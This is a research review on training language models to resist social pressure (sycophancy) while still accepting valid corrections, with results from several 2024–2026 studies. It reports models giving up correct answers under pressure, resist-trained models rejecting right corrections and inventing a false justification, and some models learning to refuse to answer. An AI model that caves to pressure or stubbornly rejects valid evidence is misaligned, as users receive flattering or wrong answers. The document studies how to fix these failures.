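Suppose that in every training example the model has answered correctly, the user objects without giving a reason, and the model is rewarded for keeping its answer. A model that weighs each objection and rejects the weak ones earns the full reward, but so does a model that never changes its answer. Nothing in these examples favours the first model over the second, which follows a simpler rule.

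In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B only on examples of resisting pressure. Before fine-tuning, the model kept its answer under pressure 28% of the time and updated correctly on good evidence 88% of the time. Afterward, it kept its answer every time, even when the pressure was worded in new ways, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only sycophancy. But it updated on evidence only 1% of the time.

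A fair test therefore has to include corrections that the model should accept. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) is one such test, with 600 items built from 272 multiple-choice questions in eight domains. Each item appears in three wordings. The benchmark measures how a model responds to expressions of doubt, appeals to authority and explicit wrong suggestions. It also measures *correction selectivity*, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

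Sinha tested seven assistants and found that those willing to update were not necessarily selective about which corrections they accepted. For example, an assistant that accepts 90% of right corrections and 80% of wrong ones updates readily but is much less selective than one that accepts 60% and 10%. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also warns against relying on a single rate of changed answers. It finds that more accurate models resist both right and wrong opinions, but that larger models can be less sycophantic without accepting fewer corrections.

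### Pressure and evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-turn test to measure how resistance training affects updating. A model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user replies, "I think the answer is [a wrong answer]. Are you sure?", and the researchers record whether the model gives in. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note supporting the correct answer, and they record whether it corrects itself. The note is either introduced neutrally or presented as the user's own claim, beginning "I think".

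The experiments tested Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-8B and two Llama models on four datasets covering common misconceptions, little-known people and places, fact-checking and algebra. Before training, the Llama models abandoned more than 70% of their correct answers under pressure, Gemma abandoned 50% and Qwen3 abandoned 17%. The models corrected 54–64% of their mistakes when given neutral notes, but only 40–56% when the same notes were presented as the user's claim.

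The researchers then trained each model on examples of resisting pressure, examples of accepting evidence, or both, first with DPO and then separately with SFT. The table shows how often one behaviour improved while another got worse across the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The first two rows count only the combinations where training achieved its goal.

| Training examples | Trade-offs with DPO | Trade-offs with SFT |
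|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | 9 of 12 | 9 of 13 |
| Accepting evidence | 7 of 13 | 9 of 14 |
| Both | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The most striking case is Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a set of claims that the model must judge true or false. The next table shows, in percentage points, how DPO changed the model's behaviour there.

| Training examples | Giving in to pressure | Accepting a neutral note | Accepting the user's note |
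|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accepting evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

On a separate set of EX-FEVER questions, the untrained model gave in to pressure 91.2% of the time and accepted 79.9% of neutral notes and 56.4% of users' notes. If its rates on the test questions were similar, then after resistance training it still gave in about 58% of the time but accepted only 26% of neutral notes and 8% of users' notes, which means it lost most of its ability to use evidence.

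Joint training removed this trade-off and improved all three measures in nine of the 16 combinations. It did worst on Qwen3, which became more likely to give in on three of the four datasets, compared with all four when it was trained only to resist pressure. Ma and colleagues consider Qwen3 the hardest case because it seldom gave in before training.

The counts somewhat overstate the conflict, because any worsening counts as a trade-off, however small. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to resist pressure, it gave in 28.2 points less often on the questions about people and places. Its acceptance rate rose 5.0 points for neutral notes but fell 1.2 points for the users' notes, and because of that drop the result still counts as a trade-off.

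The test also cannot show whether a model assesses evidence. Every note supports the correct answer, so a model that accepted all notes would score perfectly. The notes also look different from the pressure messages, so a model could pass by recognising their format.

### Do the two behaviours share components?

Ma and colleagues looked for the cause of the trade-off inside the models. They estimated which neurons changed the answer most under pressure and which changed it most when the model received evidence. Of the top 50 neurons for each behaviour, 38–90% were the same, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03% expected from random selection. Pressure and evidence also moved the models' internal states in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated directions.

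Part of this overlap may arise because both estimates compare the model's state after a follow-up message with its state before one, so components that respond to any follow-up would appear in both lists. In weight-pruning experiments by Shapira and colleagues, about a third of the weights selected for deference to users were also involved in responding to reliable sources. The weights selected for deference overlapped by only about 1% with those selected for recalling facts, so the link is specific to added claims.

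Since the overlap is incomplete, it might be possible to adjust one behaviour without the other. Ma and colleagues tried this with activation steering. They took the direction for giving in and the direction for updating, and subtracted from each the part it shared with the other. They called a setting selective if the model gave in no more often and accepted more notes of both kinds. The subtraction raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. The effects were small. There were only 120 test questions, and the largest reduction in giving in among the best settings, 10.3 points on Gemma, amounts to about four questions and came from a setting that didn't use the subtraction.

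### Training on good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had more success with *persuasion-balanced training* (PBT). They had two small language models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some with instructions to argue and others with instructions to accept or resist the other model's argument.

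The debate then branched from each reply. A reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus all the points of the replies that descended from it:

*s*(reply) = correct(reply) + Σ *s*(later replies).

For example, a reply that defends a right answer and leads to two more right answers scores 3, while one that gives in and leads to two wrong answers scores 0. The researchers paired alternative replies that gave different answers and trained models, using SFT and then DPO, to prefer the higher-scoring one. The model should resist in half of the pairs and accept in the other half.

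They also trained versions on only one kind of pair. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer in new debates. Half the arguments were meant to talk the model out of a right answer, and half were meant to correct a wrong one.

| Model and training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
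| Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| PBT | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| PBT | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| PBT | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

PBT was selective on all three models by Gupta and colleagues' standard. Mistral gave up right answers 27.7 points less often and accepted corrections 6.4 points less often, a drop well under half as large. Both Llama models accepted slightly more corrections than before. Resist-only training lowered the overall score of every model.

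In one debate, the model had answered that only Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and its opponent correctly replied that Martin Peters also scored. The model with balanced training accepted the correction, but the resist-only model rejected it, claiming that Peters's goal was an own goal by a German player.

The resistance also held when the user simply asked "Are you sure?" That question reduced the untrained 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%, but after PBT, accuracy stayed at about 73%. Resist-only training also prevented the drop, but average accuracy was only 44% even before the question, because in some runs the model had learned to refuse to answer.

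To find out how a PBT model decides, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the 8-billion-parameter model would switch answers. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the proposed one predicted its choice with 96% accuracy. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to choose the more plausible of the two answers, which works because models can often recognise a right answer that they failed to produce.

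This approach helps little when a user knows something the model cannot judge, such as the result of a recent meeting, because a correction succeeds only if the model already finds it plausible. The approach also needs questions with known answers, and the speakers in these debates were other models rather than users.

### Taking the pressure out of the model's internal state

A user's disagreement can be both pressure and evidence. To separate the two, Yang and Yeung built artificial problems in which the model must decide which of two hidden states of the world is true. The model receives clues whose accuracy is stated, so the researchers can calculate the correct probability exactly. A user then disagrees, and the prompt states how reliable that user is. The disagreement is evidence if the user is usually right, but it is worthless if the user answers at random.

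Qwen2.5-7B barely made this distinction. It switched 60% of the time when a reliable expert disagreed and 54% of the time when the prompt said that the user's answers were random.

One remedy works while the model answers and needs no training. It runs the model on a version of the prompt that keeps all the evidence but leaves out the pressure, and records the model's internal state in the last few layers. It then runs the model on the full prompt and replaces the state in those layers with the recorded one. The aim is to keep the pressure from changing what the model reports.

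With this method, the model resisted all pressure and accepted all good evidence in 300 test cases. On ordinary questions, three models that had given in to insistent users 58% to 90% of the time never did so with the method. They also followed reliable corrections 12 to 22 percentage points more often.

The near-perfect scores are less impressive because someone must first decide which words are pressure and which are evidence. A developer who could always do this could just show the model the cleaned-up prompt, so Yang and Yeung present the result as an upper bound. When they trained a small added module to produce the same effect in one run, without a cleaned-up prompt, the model resisted 73% of pressure and accepted 97% of evidence. Resistance still improved greatly with no apparent loss in updating, but they tested the module on only 50 cases.

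Another way to handle suggestions without training is to check the reasoning behind them. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 right and wrong hints on 500 mathematics problems. With a check on the reasoning process, the model followed none of the wrong hints and accepted 88% of the right ones. With four ordinary self-correction methods, it accepted every right hint but also followed about 8–11% of the wrong ones. Rejecting a right hint does little harm in mathematics because the model can work out the answer again, but it can't do that when the user is the only source of the information.

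### Training on stated reliability

*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) argues that rewarding both resistance and updating is still not enough. Such training sets typically teach a model to resist bare pressure and accept testimony, but contain no testimony that the model should reject. Changing the relative weight of the two lessons then changes only how readily the model defers.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B with different weights on the updating examples. The table compares the results with those of an alternative they developed. A random source is right half the time on a two-option question.

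| Training | Resists bare pressure | Follows a reliable source | Rejects a random source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| Resistance only | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Updating weight 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| Updating weight 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Varied, labelled reliability | about 74% | 100% | 100% |

As the model followed reliable sources more, it also followed random ones more. No weight made the model distinguish between the two, and training even weakened its limited initial ability to do so.

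In the alternative, a source contradicts the model and states how often the source is right. The model should switch exactly when this reliability *r* exceeds its own confidence *p*, which is the threshold rule for a single user. Both numbers vary between examples, so the model can't succeed by memorising which reliabilities to trust. For example, if a source's reliability is 0.75, the model should switch when it is 70% confident but not when it is 80% confident.

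The next table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B made the right decision under different kinds of training. IPO is another method that trains on preferences between responses.

| Training | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| None, but with the rule in the system prompt | 72% |
| DPO | 84% |
| DPO, with "switch" and "keep" examples drawn from different problems | 80% |
| IPO | 86% |
| SFT on the correct responses | 50% |

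Preference training worked and imitation failed, although both used the same correct responses. A likely reason is that preference training shows the model what it should not have done. If *y*<sup>+</sup> is the right response, *y*<sup>−</sup> the wrong one and *h*(*y*) the change in the log-probability of *y* since training began, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[*h*(*y*<sup>+</sup>) − *h*(*y*<sup>−</sup>)]).

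In preference training, any text the two responses share before they diverge cancels out, so the update concentrates on the decision to switch or keep an answer. Imitation raises the probability of every word in the correct response, and much of the format is the same whichever decision is made. A model can therefore learn the format and still decide without considering reliability.

The controls fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Yang and Yeung's version of DPO also included a term for imitating the correct response, so adding the contrast made the difference. DPO's advantage may not be general, since Ma and colleagues found about as many trade-offs with DPO as with SFT.

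As the trained model's confidence rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the reliability at which it switched rose from about 0.75 to 0.89, averaged over three runs. This threshold should rise with confidence, but it was too high when the model was unsure and about right when it was confident. The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of right decisions rose from 60% to 87% on average, although one of the three runs reached only 74%.

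The skill carried over to some new ways of stating reliability. The model made 81% of decisions correctly when the prompt gave reliability as a percentage instead of a decimal, but only 43% when it gave a frequency, such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". The model also learned to rely less on titles. When a senior expert with a stated accuracy of 50% disagreed with it, the model kept its answer in 85% of cases, up from 44% before training.

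A dishonest source could exploit this training by exaggerating its accuracy. When an independent audit contradicted a source's own accuracy figure, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training examples in which audits and claims conflict.

The problems also supply both numbers the rule needs. The model's confidence comes from clues in the prompt, and the source states its own reliability. Ordinary users rarely give a figure for their reliability, and the model's confidence in a fact such as a capital city comes from its training and may be wrong.

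### Matching rewards only where an attribute is irrelevant

A developer can also label each prompt pair by whether the difference between the prompts should matter, and train for invariance only where it shouldn't. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, did this for race and gender. They made 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a woman or a man, or a Black or a white person. A language model then sorted the pairs under a policy developed with experts:

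- 1,737 *invariant* pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, should receive equivalent responses.
- 379 *dependent* pairs, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, should receive different ones.
- 466 *agnostic* pairs, such as requests for advice before a blind date, allow either.

For invariant pairs, the researchers wanted responses of equal quality rather than identical wording, so they compared scores from a reward model. Comparing scores across the two prompts would be misleading because the reward model was biased. It scored identical responses higher under the prompt that mentioned a white person in 69% of comparisons, and under the prompt that mentioned a man in 74%.

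They therefore scored both sets of responses under the same prompt. If *x* and *x*′ are the two prompts, *y* and *y*′ are responses to them, and τ swaps words such as "she" and "he", the penalty is

½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))])².

Suppose *x* mentions a woman, responses written for her score 8 on average, and responses written for a man score 6 on average after the words are swapped. The first term is then ½ × 2² = 2. Any bonus that the reward model adds to every response under *x* raises both averages equally, so it cancels out.

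Demir and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on a mixture of invariant and dependent prompt pairs, applying the penalty only to the invariant pairs and using the ordinary reward for the dependent ones. On invariant pairs, judge models rated its responses as more consistent in substance and tone than those of a model trained on the ordinary reward alone. On dependent pairs, its ratings stayed close to their starting level, while the other model's fell.

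The benchmark results were less favourable. On multiple-choice questions where the right answer treats groups differently, the model with the penalty did worse than the ordinary one, so it seems to have learned some invariance in cases where invariance was wrong. On a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups grew as large as in the ordinary model. The judges' ratings are also noisy, since the three judge models agreed only moderately beyond chance.

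To use this method for opinions, a developer would have to change the labels. The request alone usually determines whether gender matters, but whether an opinion matters also depends on who holds it, what supports it and how confident the model is. The same pair could be dependent for a weak model and invariant for a stronger one that already knows the answer.

The word swap would also fail. Replacing "she" with "he" leaves most advice unchanged, but replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in a reply that confirms a user's belief about the capital of Australia would make the reply false. A user who thinks the capital is Sydney needs a correction. A developer would need to rewrite the reply while preserving its claims, or compare only the claims.

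Demir and colleagues had no formula for how responses to dependent pairs should differ, so they could not train for that difference directly. Opinions on factual questions are easier in this respect because the threshold rule provides a formula.

### Which training signals produced selectivity?

| Training signal | Did the model become selective? |
|---|---|
| Keep the answer whatever the user says | No, and it often stopped accepting evidence |
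| Resist bare pressure and accept supporting notes | In about half of the combinations of model and dataset |
| Prefer replies that lead to right answers, after good and bad arguments | Yes, on trivia questions |
| Prefer switching only when stated reliability exceeds confidence | Yes, if the source states its reliability honestly |
| Imitate correct decisions about stated reliability | No |
| Match rewards only where the attribute is irrelevant | Partly, for race and gender |

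The two clear successes have similar training data. In both, challenges of the same form are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the model compares a better response with a worse one. The correct choice also depends on information available to the model. In PBT, that information is the model's own knowledge of the answers, and in the reliability training, it is a number in the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues tried two modified versions of BCT. Both relied on imitation and gave the model no such sign in the prompt, which may explain why neither made the model selective.

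Neither success covers a bare opinion from an ordinary user, because the prompt gives no reliability figure and the model may not know the answer. The model would have to infer how much the user knows from signs such as how they describe a problem or whether they have seen it themselves. Yang and Yeung leave open whether their method would work when the user's reliability is only implied.
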